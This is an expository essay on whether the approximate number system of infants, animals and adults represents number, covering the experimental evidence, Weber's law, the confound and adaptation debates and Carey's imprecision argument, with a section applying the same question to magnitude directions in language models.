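# Do analog magnitude systems represent number? The debate about animals and infants, and its application to neural networks

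## The approximate number system and the question of what it represents

The approximate number system (ANS) is the mental system that infants, many animals and adults who are not counting use to estimate how many things they see or hear. It requires no number words or schooling. Its estimates are rough, so it is easy to tell twenty things from ten at a glance but hard to tell eleven from ten. The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene popularized it as the "number sense" in his 1997 book of that name. Something similar seems to exist in goldfish, newborn chicks and honeybees, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Cognitive Foundations and Epistemology of Arithmetic and Geometry*.

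Using either name means taking a side in a dispute. Psychologists usually hold that the system represents number. Critics reply that it represents either something that correlates with number, such as the total area of the dots on a screen, or a property similar to number but not number itself. The dispute now also applies to artificial neural networks, especially language models, because some of them have internal codes that vary in a graded way with the size of a number.

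### What six-month-olds can tell apart

Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, relied on the fact that babies get bored. Sixteen six-month-olds watched a series of displays of black dots. Half saw only 8 dots at a time and half only 16, with the size and position of the dots changing from display to display. Once a baby's looking time had fallen by half (or after 14 displays), the baby saw six test displays that alternated between 8 and 16 dots. Twelve of the sixteen babies looked longer at the number that was new to them. On average, babies looked for 6.2 seconds at the new number and 4.7 at the old one. Another sixteen babies, tested the same way with 8 and 12 dots, looked about equally long at both.

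More dots usually means more ink and more crowding, so a baby might react to those rather than to number. Xu and Spelke controlled for this differently in the two phases. In the first phase, the 8-dot displays had bigger dots, so both groups saw the same total dot area but different densities. In the test phase, all dots were the same size and all displays had the same density, halfway between the two earlier densities, so total area doubled when number did. Each group preferred the number it had not seen. Density cannot explain this, because both test displays differed equally from the density a baby had got used to. Total area cannot explain it either, because both groups had got used to the same area and should have preferred the same test display.

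Xu and Spelke also say they controlled for the length of the dots' outlines, but their own measurements don't support this. Based on the average diameters they give, the outlines in the first phase totaled about 46 centimeters for 8 dots and 65 for 16, while at test they totaled about 38 and 75. A baby who tracked total outline length would therefore also have found the new number to be the bigger change.

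The later experiments with sounds are important because sounds have no outlines. *Core systems of number* (Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke, 2004) reviews studies in which infants heard sequences of sounds and showed the same limits as with dots. Six-month-olds needed one number to be twice the other, but by nine months a ratio of 2:3 was enough. The review also reports that six-month-olds can tell 16 dots from 32 but not from 24. The difference between 16 and 24 is 8 dots, the same as between 8 and 16, which they can tell apart.

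Precision improves with age. In *Number discrimination in 10-month-old infants*, Xu and Arriaga (2007) found that ten-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 12 but not from 10. Hyde and Spelke (2010) put the limit at a ratio of 3:4 for preschool children and 7:8 for adults.

### Weber's law

In all these results, how easily a subject can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. This is Weber's law. In its classical form, the smallest difference from a quantity that a subject can detect is a constant fraction of that quantity, called the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 10 from 12, 20 from 24 and 50 from 60.

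A simple model of noisy estimates yields the law. *Are there rapid feedback effects on Approximate Number System acuity?* sets out the version that most studies of acuity use. Each time a person looks at n dots, the ANS produces an estimate. The estimates vary from one occasion to the next in a bell curve with mean n and standard deviation wn, where w is a fixed number for that person. Larger collections therefore get noisier estimates, in strict proportion. To compare two collections the person takes the difference between the two estimates. That difference also varies in a bell curve, with mean n₁ − n₂ and standard deviation w√(n₁² + n₂²), because the variances of two independent estimates add. How well the two collections can be told apart is the size of the mean difference measured in standard deviations:

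d = |n₁ − n₂| / (w √(n₁² + n₂²))

The person errs when noise flips the sign of the difference. The probability of an error is the area under the bell curve beyond d. With w = 0.2, the values are as follows.

| Comparison | Discriminability d | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 against 16 | 2.24 | about 1 percent |
| 8 against 12 | 1.39 | about 8 percent |
| 16 against 24 | 1.39 | about 8 percent |
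| 7 against 8 | 0.47 | about 32 percent |

The second and third rows agree because multiplying both numbers by the same factor multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by that factor. The factor cancels, so only the ratio of the two numbers affects the result.

A w of 0.2 is realistic for adults. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) reviews experiments in which people pressed a key a set number of times, either too fast to count or while saying "the" at every press. The spread of their totals was about 0.2 times the average. Feigenson and colleagues note that the spread also grows in proportion to the average when rats have learned to press a lever a certain number of times. A six-month-old's w must be larger, but looking times can't determine its value because they don't give a percentage of correct answers. If w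 were 0.5, the expected error rate would be about 19 percent for 8 against 16 and 29 percent for 8 against 12. In the model, errors increase gradually between the two comparisons, and "fails with 8 against 12" means only that sixteen babies showed no reliable difference in looking.

Two cautions apply to these figures. The model's w is the spread of the noise, while a classical Weber fraction comes from a behavioral threshold, so the two can differ even for the same subject. Both also depend on the task. In Nieder's comparison, humans and macaques had the same average Weber fraction, 0.55, when they matched displays of up to 30 dots from memory. Crows had a Weber fraction of 1.42, but the same crows had achieved 0.49 with small numbers in a task that required finer distinctions.

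Weber's law also holds, at least roughly, for perceived weight, duration and distance. If an animal's choices follow the law, that is good evidence that the animal estimates some quantity, but it doesn't show which one. A rival model, in which estimates lie on a logarithmic scale with constant noise, predicts nearly the same choices.

### Small collections

The law breaks down for very small collections. Feigenson and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants of 10 and 12 months watched an adult put crackers one at a time into two buckets and then chose a bucket. The infants chose the larger amount with 1 against 2 and with 2 against 3, but chose at random with 1 against 4. By the formula above, 1 against 4 should be the easiest of the three by a wide margin.

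Most researchers conclude that a second system keeps track of up to three or four individual objects at a time. It is exact up to that limit but fails with larger groups. It also need not represent number, since a baby can keep track of two objects by representing each one, without representing the number two. Adults can also tell at a glance how many objects are in a group of up to about four. Psychologists call this subitizing, and many attribute it to this system.

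It is still unclear whether small and large numbers are handled by separate systems. The University of Bonn's *Nerve cells can detect small numbers of things better than large numbers of things* (2023) describes recordings from single neurons in 17 epilepsy patients who judged whether the number of dots in a group was odd or even. Neurons that responded most to small numbers were more selective, apparently because each one suppressed its neighbors, and the researchers took this as evidence for a separate mechanism below about five. On the other side, *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* (Cai, Hofstetter and colleagues, 2021) reports brain scans that showed responses to small and large numbers in the same maps. The debate about what the approximate number system represents is mostly about larger collections, where tracking objects one by one doesn't help.

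### Number neurons

Recordings from animals show what an ANS estimate might look like in the brain. Nieder, Freedman and Miller (2002), in *Representation of the Quantity of Visual Items in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, trained two monkeys to look at one to five dots, wait a second, and release a lever if the next display had the same number. Roughly a third of the 352 neurons they recorded in the prefrontal cortex changed their firing with the number of dots. Each of these neurons fired most for one number and progressively less for numbers further from it. One that fired most for four also fired, more weakly, for three and five. Tuning was broader in neurons that fired most for larger numbers, much as Weber's law predicts.

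Most of these cells responded much the same whether the dots were crowded or spread out, arranged in a line, or replaced by a mixture of shapes. The cells also seem to matter for the monkey's behavior. When it answered wrongly, activity for the preferred number during the wait fell to 72 percent of its level on correct trials. The tuning can exist without number training. *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number" in primate parietal and prefrontal cortices* (2013) reports such cells in monkeys that had never learned a number task.

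Other cells respond to number in a graded way, with no preferred number. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found neurons in the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, whose activity varied this way with the number of dots from 2 to 32.

Neurons of the first kind are usually called "number neurons", but the name doesn't settle whether they represent number. A cell that fires most when four dots appear carries information about how many dots there are. Whether the cell, or the system it belongs to, represents the number four is a further question, and answering it requires some philosophical vocabulary.

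### Content, format and mode of presentation

A clock with hands and a digital clock that both show twenty to four represent the same time of day, which philosophers call their content. They differ in format, since one represents the time by the angles of its hands and the other by a string of digits. They also present the time differently. The hands move smoothly and leave the exact minute a little vague, while the digits give the exact minute but don't show the hour gradually passing. The way a representation presents its object is called its mode of presentation, and it can vary while the content stays the same.

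*The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, by the philosophers Clarke and Beck (2021), defends the usual view that the approximate number system (ANS) represents number, largely by comparing an infant's estimate of eight dots with an adult's thought that there are exactly eight. The obvious difference between them could be in content, with the infant representing something other than number, or in format and mode of presentation, with both representing number but the infant doing so vaguely. The imprecision of the ANS does not show which explanation is right.

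Some people find it odd that anyone could perceive a number, since numbers are abstract and have no location. Clarke and Beck answer that perceiving number doesn't require seeing the number seven as an object. Someone who sees a red apple attributes redness to it, and might likewise see the apples on a table as seven in number.

If the approximate number system represents number, a further question is which kind of number. The natural numbers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rational numbers include these and every other ratio of two whole numbers, such as 7/2. The real numbers add the irrational numbers, such as √2, which cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers. A system that only tallies whole things would seem to need only the natural numbers, but one that also tracks proportions, such as four blue dots to every yellow one, might need the rationals.

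The German logician Gottlob Frege pointed out in the 1880s that a pile of cards has no number until somebody fixes what to count. It is one deck, four suits or 52 cards. The pile's weight doesn't depend on such a choice. Clarke and Beck, following the philosopher Tyler Burge, call number's dependence on what is counted its second-order character. Researchers can test for it, because a system that only measured area or density should not respond to how a scene divides into items.

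### The candidates

The main proposals for the content of ANS representations, with some of their defenders, are these:

- Continuous quantities: the system tracks area, density, brightness and the like, and never number itself (Titia Gebuis, Tali Leibovich and their colleagues).
- Numerosities: it tracks a number-like property that is distinct from the numbers of arithmetic (Markus Pantsar, Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt).
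- Pure magnitudes: it tracks quantities that stand in ratios and can be added, but that are neither specifically discrete nor specifically continuous, an idea from ancient Greek mathematics (Burge).
- Natural numbers: it tracks 1, 2, 3 and so on, imprecisely (Brian Ball, and by default many psychologists who do not raise the question).
- Rational numbers: it tracks whole numbers and also ratios between them (Clarke and Beck).
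- Real numbers: it tracks points on a continuous number line, most of which are irrational (Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman).

"Numerosity" has two senses in this debate. Many psychologists use it to mean how many items a collection has, and nobody denies that the ANS responds to numerosity in that sense under some conditions. The word can also name a substitute for number, and numerosity is a rival candidate for what the ANS represents only in that second sense.

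Green (2016) takes a more deflationary view in *Infant Number Knowledge*, arguing that telling two collections apart requires representing only which is greater, not the size of either. This fits a simple choice between two buckets better than it fits the match-to-sample task, where a monkey has to remember one quantity and later pick it out from among both larger and smaller ones.

### The same question about a language model

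At each layer, a neural network computes a list of activation values, called a hidden state, for each piece of its input. A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each value, which in a large language model means thousands of dimensions. A model given the numerals 10, 20, 50 and 100 computes a point for each. If these points fall in order of size along a line through the space, the direction of that line is a magnitude direction. The parietal cells that respond in a graded way from 2 to 32 dots are the closest parallel among the brain findings above.

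Researchers look for such directions with a probe, a simple model trained to predict the number from the hidden state and tested on cases it has not seen. Neuroscientists do much the same with brains. In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026) trained a classifier on the activity of 246 neurons in monkeys that were about to make between one and five hand movements. It picked the right number 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and most of its mistakes were off by one. A classifier trained only on trials with dots was 60.3 percent correct on trials that used an Arabic numeral instead.

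A successful probe shows that a network or a monkey's brain contains the information, but not that the network or the monkey uses it. Researchers can test for use by shifting the network's hidden state along the magnitude direction and checking whether the output changes as predicted, for instance whether the model now treats the number as larger. The cruder equivalent in brains is to switch a region off. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reports a test of this kind on the parietal region that neuroscientists most often link to approximate number. Given this result, a region could show plenty of number-related activity and still have no special role in the judgment.

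Suppose that positions along a magnitude direction follow the logarithm of the number, as researchers have reported for some language models. The distance from 8 to 16 is then the same as the distance from 16 to 32. If the model compares numbers by their positions, with a little noise, it will compare 8 with 16 more accurately than 8 with 12, and 8 with 12 exactly as accurately as 16 with 24. Infants show the same pattern, and the same interpretations are possible for the model. The direction might represent natural numbers in a compressed format, real numbers (since positions on a line vary continuously), or a magnitude that is not specifically number. It might also follow something that only correlates with size, such as how many digits the numeral has. But infants have to extract the number from a scatter of dots, while a language model usually receives a written numeral that specifies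 the number exactly.

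## Number or continuous quantity: the arguments from biased judgments and from confounds

The most skeptical view of the ANS is that it tracks only continuous quantities, so that infants, animals and adults judge how many things there are by how much of something there is. *Sensory-integration system rather than approximate number system underlies numerosity processing* (Gebuis, Cohen Kadosh and Gevers, 2016) defends this view, and Tali Leibovich and colleagues published a similar critique in 2017. Both papers rely on two arguments, one starting from the fact that irrelevant features of a display bias people's judgments of number, and the other from the fact that no experimenter can change the number of dots without changing something else. Clarke and Beck call these the arguments from congruency and from confounds, and they reject both.

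### Biased judgments

Adults who see dots flashed on a screen tend to give higher estimates when the dots have a larger convex hull, the smallest outline that encloses them all. Dot size and density also affect their estimates. When people compare two groups, they usually do better if the group with more dots also has the bigger dots or the larger total area. Psychologists call such trials congruent, and the difference in performance a congruency effect. The effect occurs even with written numerals, where people are slower to pick the larger of two numbers if it is printed in smaller type.

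The argument from these biases runs as follows.

1. The ANS, as its defenders describe it, strips out size, density and similar features and passes on number alone.
2. If such a system produced people's number judgments, changing those features while keeping the number the same would not affect the judgments.
3. It does affect them.
4. So no such system produces people's number judgments.

The description in premise 1 fits an influential model from 1993 by Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux. In the model, a "normalization" stage turns each item into a standard unit whatever its size, and an accumulator then adds up the units. Gebuis and colleagues consider two ways to reconcile this with the biases, and object to both. The first is that normalization might be imperfect. Crowded dots should then be hard to separate, making dense displays look less numerous, but people judge sparse displays to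 be less numerous. The second is that the other features might interfere later, when people choose a response, much as the word "green" printed in red slows people who have to name the ink color. Larger features should then always push estimates up, but in some studies people gave higher estimates to displays with a smaller total area. Gebuis and colleagues also question the use of a system that extracts number but then lets other features change the answer. It would be little help in choosing the line with fewer people at passport control if the size of the people affected the judgment.

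Clarke and Beck reply that the argument would also rule out perception of other quantities. Size, brightness and distance bias people's judgments of duration, yet nobody concludes that people can't perceive duration. Number also biases judgments of area and density, often at least as strongly as area and density bias judgments of number. By the same reasoning, people would not represent area either, and the skeptic would have no alternative quantity to propose in place of number.

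The evidence for biases in either direction is weaker than it looks, because most of it depends on the physical area of the dots, which differs from the total area people perceive. Barth and Shusterman, in *Numerical cognition needs more and better distinctions, not fewer*, point out that some apparent congruency effects disappear when the analysis uses perceived area instead. This weakens both the skeptics' argument and Clarke and Beck's claim that number biases area, but it doesn't affect Clarke and Beck's comparison with duration.

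ANS estimates are noisy, and combining a noisy estimate with a correlated cue usually improves it. This helps answer the passport question, which assumes that the ANS delivers an accurate figure that something else then spoils. Suppose there are 20 people in a line. With a w of 0.2, ANS estimates have a standard deviation of 4. Suppose the length of the line gives a separate estimate with independent errors and a standard deviation of 6. The best weighted average gives the ANS estimate a weight of 0.69 and the length estimate a weight of 0.31, which reduces the standard deviation to about 3.3. If the people in this line are standing far apart, so that the estimate from length is 30, the combined estimate will average about 23. It is biased in this case but more accurate over many lines. Clarke and Beck suggest that subjects may combine estimates in a similar way.

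So we should expect biased judgments whether people combine a noisy estimate of number with other inputs or use only the other inputs. The bias argument doesn't rule out a system that represents number, but its failure isn't evidence that such a system exists.

### Why no display varies number alone

The total area of a group of dots is their number multiplied by their average area. If an experimenter doubles the number and keeps the total area constant, the average area must halve. If the average area stays the same, the total area doubles. The confound argument is based on the fact that the number of dots cannot change without changing at least one of these two areas.

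1. Any two displays that differ in number also differ in some continuous quantity.
2. Subjects can use several continuous quantities at once and can switch between them from trial to trial.
3. The usual controls ensure only that no single quantity gives the right answer throughout an experiment.
4. So success under the usual controls does not show that subjects represent number.

One common control keeps total area constant in half the trials and dot size constant in the other half. A subject could still get every trial right by choosing the smaller dots in the first kind of trial and the larger total area in the second. Gebuis and colleagues raise the same objection to infant experiments, which usually control some features while the infant is getting bored and others at test, as Xu and Spelke's study does.

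There is some evidence that subjects do combine cues and switch between them. In one experiment that Gebuis and colleagues describe, the congruency effect grew as more cues became available, and the combined effect was roughly equal to the sum of the separate effects. In another, monkeys seemed to judge numbers from 1 to 9 well when the researchers pooled all the trials, but separate analyses of each type of area control indicated that the monkeys had probably been using surface area. Fish that could tell a shoal of 8 from a shoal of 12 lost their preference for the larger one when both shoals were equally dense.

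Averaging brain recordings across trials can also confound number with area. Researchers often hold area constant in half the trials, let it grow with number in the rest, and average all the trials for each number. Area still grows with number in the averages, so a neuron that responded to area would seem to respond to number. Gebuis and colleagues extend this criticism to recordings from monkeys. The criticism is more convincing for cells whose activity keeps rising with number than for cells that respond most to four dots and less to five.

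Gebuis and colleagues propose a "sensory-integration" system in place of the ANS. To compare two displays, it gives more weight to cues on which the displays differ more. Some cues may point to the wrong display, and the system picks the display that the weighted cues favor overall. When two numbers are close, the displays usually differ less on these cues as well, which would explain why close numbers are hard to tell apart. The theory also predicts that people will be poor at estimating the number of items in a single group, since they have nothing to compare it with. Such estimates can be off by 50 percent, and they improve when people first see a reference group of known size. But that could also be because people are unsure which number word goes with which ANS estimate.

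Clarke and Beck distinguish a strong and a weak version of the confound argument. According to the strong version, no experiment could ever decide between number and the alternatives. They reply that scientists rarely exclude every alternative in one experiment, and that psychologists study infants' understanding of causation and agency despite the same limitation. According to the weak version, the evidence so far is only insufficient. Clarke and Beck reply that skeptics may not choose a new set of cues after each result, but must fix in advance a rule that specifies which cues subjects will use and predicts their performance across many experiments.

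Pelland (2022), in *The Discrete, the Continuous, and the Approximate Number System*, asks what would select the right cue on each trial. A system that reliably selects whichever quantity correlates with number is doing roughly what the ANS is supposed to do. Buijsman (2021), in *Second-order characteristics don't favor a number-representing ANS*, denies that the skeptics' explanation is ad hoc, because a system that integrates cues should show a shifting mixture of influences. This is a fair point, but a theory that allows any mixture predicts very little until somebody specifies how much weight each cue gets.

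### Which weights would give number

Since total area is number times average dot area, the logarithms of these quantities satisfy

log(number) = log(total area) − log(average dot area)

A system that gave total area a weight of 1 and dot area a weight of −1 on this scale would therefore track number exactly, without counting anything. With slightly different weights, it would track number with a bias. So a system can both integrate cues and track number, and the useful experimental question is how close people's weights are to those that track number exactly.

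DeWind and colleagues (2015) measured how the number, size and spacing of dots each affected people's judgments of which group had more. Clarke and Beck report that number had more influence than size or spacing. But people were asked to judge number, so this shows that they can largely ignore size and spacing when they try, not that they notice number first.

An experiment by Cicchini and colleagues (2016), described in Burr's *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?* (2026), avoids that limitation. Subjects saw three groups of dots and had to find the odd one out. Two groups were identical, with 24 dots each, and the third differed in area, density or both. The number of dots is the area they occupy multiplied by their density, so changes in area and density can add to or cancel each other's effect on number. Without being told to attend to number, subjects were best at spotting the odd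 group when area and density rose or fell together, which changes the number most. They were worst when one rose as the other fell and the number stayed the same.

Frank Keil and Sami Yousif (2020) objected that such comparisons should use perceived area instead of mathematical area. When they used perceived area, they found that people were no longer more sensitive to number than to area. This is a problem for the claim that number is the most prominent feature of a display, but less of one for the claim that people represent number at all. Clarke and Beck note that Yousif and Keil accept that perceived area can't fully explain number estimates, and that Yousif and Keil also accept that the visual system can extract number but doubt that it does so directly.

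Density has a clearer role when dots are very crowded. Burr reports that at moderate densities the smallest difference in number people can detect grows in proportion to the number of dots, as Weber's law requires, but at high densities it grows only with the square root of the number. In the center of the visual field, this change happens at about 2.3 dots per square degree, roughly the density at which people can no longer pick out separate dots. If people judged every display by density, it would be odd for the pattern to change at that point.

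### The analogy with depth

Clarke and Beck argue that the ANS could represent number even if it worked entirely from area, density and other continuous quantities. They compare it to depth perception. The visual system uses cues such as the difference between the two eyes' images, the way nearby things shift more when the head moves, and the focusing of the eyes, yet it represents depth and not just those cues.

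The analogy needs justification, since otherwise anyone could call any mixture of cues a representation of anything. Clarke and Beck justify it by arguing that saying the visual system represents depth explains things that a list of cues does not. The system may rely on different cues in different scenes, but the resulting judgments are about distance in each, and one can predict them largely from the distances that people perceive. Saying that the system represents depth also explains why it uses those particular cues together. If people's number judgments are similarly consistent when the available cues change, there is the same reason to think that the ANS represents number.

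Some of the skeptics accept this. Bert Reynvoet ran many of the bias studies with Gebuis. In *Weighted numbers*, Marinova, Fedele and Reynvoet say that those studies mainly challenged the idea that people extract number directly and independently of other features. They agree that the result of integrating cues can count as a representation of number. Gebuis, Cohen Kadosh and Gevers (2017) do not, and maintain that people have no number sense and only weigh continuous quantities. They also reject the compromise they find in Leibovich and colleagues' paper, where a number sense and continuous quantities work together.

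A weak point of the analogy is that depth is clearly useful, while an animal may have little use for number itself. Gebuis and colleagues cite chimpanzees that prefer fewer pieces of food if the total amount is larger. If a system evolved to find the larger amount of food, perhaps its output represents amount, even when it also varies with number. The best test is a case where amount and number do not vary together.

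### Connected dots

In 2009, Steven Franconeri and colleagues and Lixia He and colleagues independently published experiments of this kind. Subjects saw two groups of squares, circles or dots, along with some thin lines they were told to ignore, and said which group had more items. When lines joined items in pairs, like dumbbells, subjects underestimated the number of items. A small break in each line greatly reduced the effect, according to Clarke and Beck, although it hardly changed the display's area, density or other continuous features.

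The lines connecting the dots also add ink. Burr points out that if people judged number by the amount of texture, connecting dots should make a group look more numerous, but it looks less numerous. The natural explanation is that the visual system treats each dumbbell as one object and estimates the number of objects. This fits Frege's point that a pile of cards has a number only once somebody decides what to count. Clarke and Beck also use the effect to argue against the view that analog magnitude systems represent pure magnitudes.

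Buijsman offers a different explanation that combines cue integration with the separate system that tracks up to three or four individual objects. Connected pairs stand out, so the tracking system may track them and interfere with a judgment that otherwise depends on continuous cues. The original experiments do not rule this out. Those by He and colleagues never connected more than two pairs, and Franconeri and colleagues' fourth experiment joined four circles into two dumbbells. Some of Franconeri and colleagues' other experiments had more connected squares, but their connected and unconnected displays also differed in continuous features. Buijsman asks for experiments with many connected dots and better controls.

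Some later work partly addresses this. Michele Fornaciai and colleagues (2016) found that 20 dots joined into ten pairs also looked less numerous than 20 separate dots. Ten pairs are far too many for a system that can track only three or four objects. Such a system might still pick up a few of the pairs and lower the estimate, but it is not obvious why it would do this with joined dots and not with separate ones. Burr also reports that the effect is much weaker in very dense displays, where people can't pick out individual items.

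If object tracking only interferes with the cue-integration system from outside, the dumbbell effect is not evidence about what that system represents. But if the estimate for large groups depends on how the scene divides into objects, then object boundaries are another cue the system uses to estimate number, much as the visual system uses several cues to estimate depth. Adding segmentation to the cue-integration theory improves it, but also brings it closer to the view it was meant to replace. The evidence favors the claim that the estimate depends on segmentation, though an experiment with many dumbbells, with and without small breaks in the lines, would be more decisive.

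### Matching sounds to dots

An array of dots has a total area and a convex hull, but a sequence of tones doesn't. If subjects can match the number of tones to the number of dots, they can't be relying on a feature that belongs only to sights or only to sounds.

Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009) tested this with newborns. The babies heard sequences with a certain number of sounds and then saw pictures with the same or a different number of items. How long they looked depended on whether the numbers matched. According to Clarke and Beck, controls indicated that success again depended on the ratio between the numbers.

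Leibovich and colleagues raised three doubts about such findings. First, only two of six studies had found this kind of matching in infants. Second, newborns see poorly and may not be able to separate nearby items. Third, a baby who has heard a lot may simply look for a picture with a lot in it. Pelland replies that failures to replicate show how hard the experiments are but don't invalidate the positive results, and he cites researchers who found that newborns can pick out individual objects. That finding answers the doubt about eyesight but not the third doubt, since a baby could link "a lot" of sound with "a lot" of picture without representing the number of either.

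Results from older subjects make that explanation harder to defend. Hilary Barth and colleagues asked preschoolers who were too young to count reliably whether there were more dots or more tones. The children did about as well as when they compared dots with dots. Adults who had no time to count showed a similar pattern. Gebuis and colleagues object that the adult test may have been too insensitive to detect a drop in performance when subjects compared across senses. One of the three ratios was so easy that subjects got about 90 percent right, and another was so hard that they were close to guessing. At the middle ratio, subjects did moderately worse when comparing across senses. Clarke and Beck see no problem in such a drop, because area and density can help subjects compare two visible groups but not tones with dots. They think the subjects' ability to compare across senses at all still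 needs explaining.

Gebuis and colleagues explain cross-modal matching by proposing that sight and hearing have separate integration systems, each of which produces an estimate, and that people then compare the two estimates. But the estimates can be compared only if they are on a common scale. Area, pitch and loudness can't provide one, but number or a more general kind of magnitude could. Cross-modal matching is therefore strong evidence against the view that people use only sensory quantities such as area, but weaker evidence that the common scale is specifically number.

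### The dispute over number adaptation

After you look at a waterfall for a minute, the rocks beside it seem to drift upward. Vision scientists call this effect adaptation, and many treat adaptation to a feature as a sign that the visual system represents that feature. In 2008 David Burr and John Ross reported that people adapt to number. In their best-known demonstration, viewers stare at a point between about 200 dots on the left and about 10 on the right. After 30 seconds, two identical groups of about 30 dots replace them, and the group on the right looks much more numerous. In one condition, adapting to 400 dots made 100 dots look like about 30.

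Frank Durgin objected in 2008 that people might be adapting to density rather than number. Later experimenters varied the area that the dots occupied, to separate density from number, and still found adaptation. Other researchers reported that a long series of tones could make a group of dots look less numerous. Clarke and Beck cited this research in 2021 as part of the evidence for the ANS. Three years later Clarke co-wrote a paper that questioned whether number adaptation exists.

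Yousif, Clarke and Brannon (2024), in *Number adaptation*, point to two findings that number adaptation does not easily explain. In one study, adaptation disappeared when the dots changed from blue to green, even though it is supposed to carry over from sounds to sights. It is also hard to see for oneself that a moderate group of dots looks larger after adapting to a few, as it is supposed to. They propose instead an "old news" hypothesis, that the visual system tends to filter out things that haven't changed. After a viewer has looked at 200 dots, the visual system mistakes many of the new dots for old ones and filters them out, so the viewer actually sees fewer dots.

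Their first experiment tested this by varying where the new dots appeared. On one side of the screen, every new dot was in the same place as an old one, while on the other side none of them were. Observers chose the side without overlap as more numerous 59 percent of the time. When the researchers added a 400-millisecond gap between the displays, as some earlier studies had done, the overall effect vanished, although a weaker one remained in the trials they had chosen in advance as critical.

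Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2024) reply in *Number adaptation* that these effects are far too small to explain adaptation. A preference of 59 percent corresponds to about a third of the smallest difference people can notice, while ordinary adaptation is more than twice that difference. In their experiment, people adapted to 100 dots for five seconds and then judged a group of 50. The group seemed to have about 35 percent fewer dots, whether all, some or none of its dots overlapped with the old ones. After people adapted to 6 dots, a group of 12 seemed to have 16 percent more. The old-news hypothesis can't explain that increase, because filtering can only remove dots.

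They also cite evidence that adaptation changes what people see, not just how they answer. People are least confident when two groups look equal to them. After adaptation, the point of lowest confidence moved along with the point at which the groups seemed equal. When researchers used rewards to shift people's answers instead, the point of lowest confidence did not move.

In *Refreshing The Conversation About Adaptation And Perceived Numerosity* (2025), Durgin agreed that the criticisms of number adaptation were well motivated but doubted that the filtering applies to specific dots, since adaptation builds up over time. He added two experiments meant to strengthen the critique, in part by re-examining claims about how people compare number and density. Yousif, Clarke and Brannon rejected both replies in *Seven reasons to (still) doubt the existence of number adaptation*. Burr has since added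 a demonstration in which adaptation still occurs even though the dots wander at random, so that old and new dots don't match in position.

The old-news hypothesis in its original form looks too weak to explain the size of the effect or the increase after adapting to small numbers. But this doesn't show that people adapt to number. The results with blue and green dots remain puzzling, and the evidence from sounds, which would rule out density most clearly, is disputed. Yousif and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of tones on dots, while Burr and colleagues count eight studies that found adaptation from sequences of stimuli or movements. If number adaptation does not exist, Clarke and Beck would lose one of their arguments that people perceive number, but the dumbbell effect and the matching of sounds to dots do not depend on it.

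## Whether an imprecise system can represent natural numbers

Even if the skeptics about area and density are wrong and the ANS does respond to how many things there are, it responds only roughly. Under the model of noisy estimates, an adult with a w of 0.2 who sees eight dots and nine dots picks the larger group about 66 percent of the time. But the number eight is exactly one more than seven and one less than nine, so many researchers have concluded that a system like the ANS can't represent it. Clarke and Beck call this the argument from imprecision and think it may be the most prominent objection to the usual view. The argument, including a premise that its defenders tend to leave unstated, goes as follows.

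1. Natural numbers are essentially exact. Each differs from the next by exactly one.
2. The ANS is not sensitive to this exactness.
3. To represent something, a system must be sensitive to its essential properties.
4. So the ANS does not represent natural numbers.

The conclusion doesn't follow without premise 3. A person's weight is exact too, and someone who says a man is as heavy as a football player still represents his weight, though imprecisely.

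### Carey's position

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey gave the best-known version of the argument in her 2009 book *The Origin of Concepts*. She says that the ANS represents number but denies that it can represent the natural numbers. As Barth and Shusterman point out, she describes its states as "explicit symbols of approximate cardinal values of sets", where the cardinal value of a set is how many members it has. In a lecture described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Origin of One*, she says that people's other evolved systems for dealing with quantity can't represent the natural numbers either. On her account, people get the natural numbers from counting, a cultural invention that each child has to learn.

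Burge objected in 2010 that these claims are hard to reconcile. Philosophers often identify the natural numbers with the sizes of finite sets. If the size of an eight-member set is the natural number eight, then a system that represents that size also represents the number.

Clarke and Beck discuss Brian Ball's 2017 suggestion that cardinal numbers and natural numbers might have different definitions. Cardinal numbers would depend on Hume's principle, which states that two collections have the same number exactly when their members pair off one to one. Natural numbers would depend on the successor function, which takes each number to the next. Carey could then hold that the ANS is sensitive to Hume's principle but not to the successor function. Clarke and Beck see no evidence that the ANS is sensitive to Hume's principle. Carey can't easily accept that claim either, because she has since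 argued, in a paper with the psychologist David Barner, that the ANS can't represent one-to-one correspondence.

Barth and Shusterman resolve the conflict differently, saying that Clarke and Beck mistake Carey's claim about a whole system for a claim about its individual states. Carey says that having an ANS is not enough to give a child the concept of a natural number. Each ANS state could still stand for the size of some set. Their reading seems to fit her book as a whole better, though some of her sentences about eight and nine suggest the other.

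### Is there a point where discrimination stops?

In the first of her two arguments, Carey writes that "the difference between eight and nine is not experienced at all", because the approximate number system (ANS) can't distinguish them. If that were true, there would be little reason to say that the system represents eight rather than nine.

Halberda (2016), in *Epistemic Limitations and Precise Estimates in Analog Magnitude Representation*, replies that this misunderstands Weber's law. The law describes a smooth decline in accuracy as two numbers get closer, with no ratio at which accuracy suddenly drops to chance. The "just noticeable difference" is only the point where accuracy reaches a level that researchers have chosen, although the phrase suggests a sudden drop. More than 10,000 people aged 10 to 85 judged which of two briefly flashed groups had more dots. Their accuracy fell gradually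 from the easiest ratio, such as 20 against 10, to the hardest, such as 8 against 7, where it was still above chance. In a 1965 study, one pigeon got about 70 percent right with 45 against 50.

In the model, even the representations of 999 and 1,000 differ. A person with a w of 0.2 would choose the larger number about 50.14 percent of the time, and it would take around half a million trials to distinguish that clearly from chance. Such an experiment is impractical, but Halberda's claim is about what the system can distinguish in principle.

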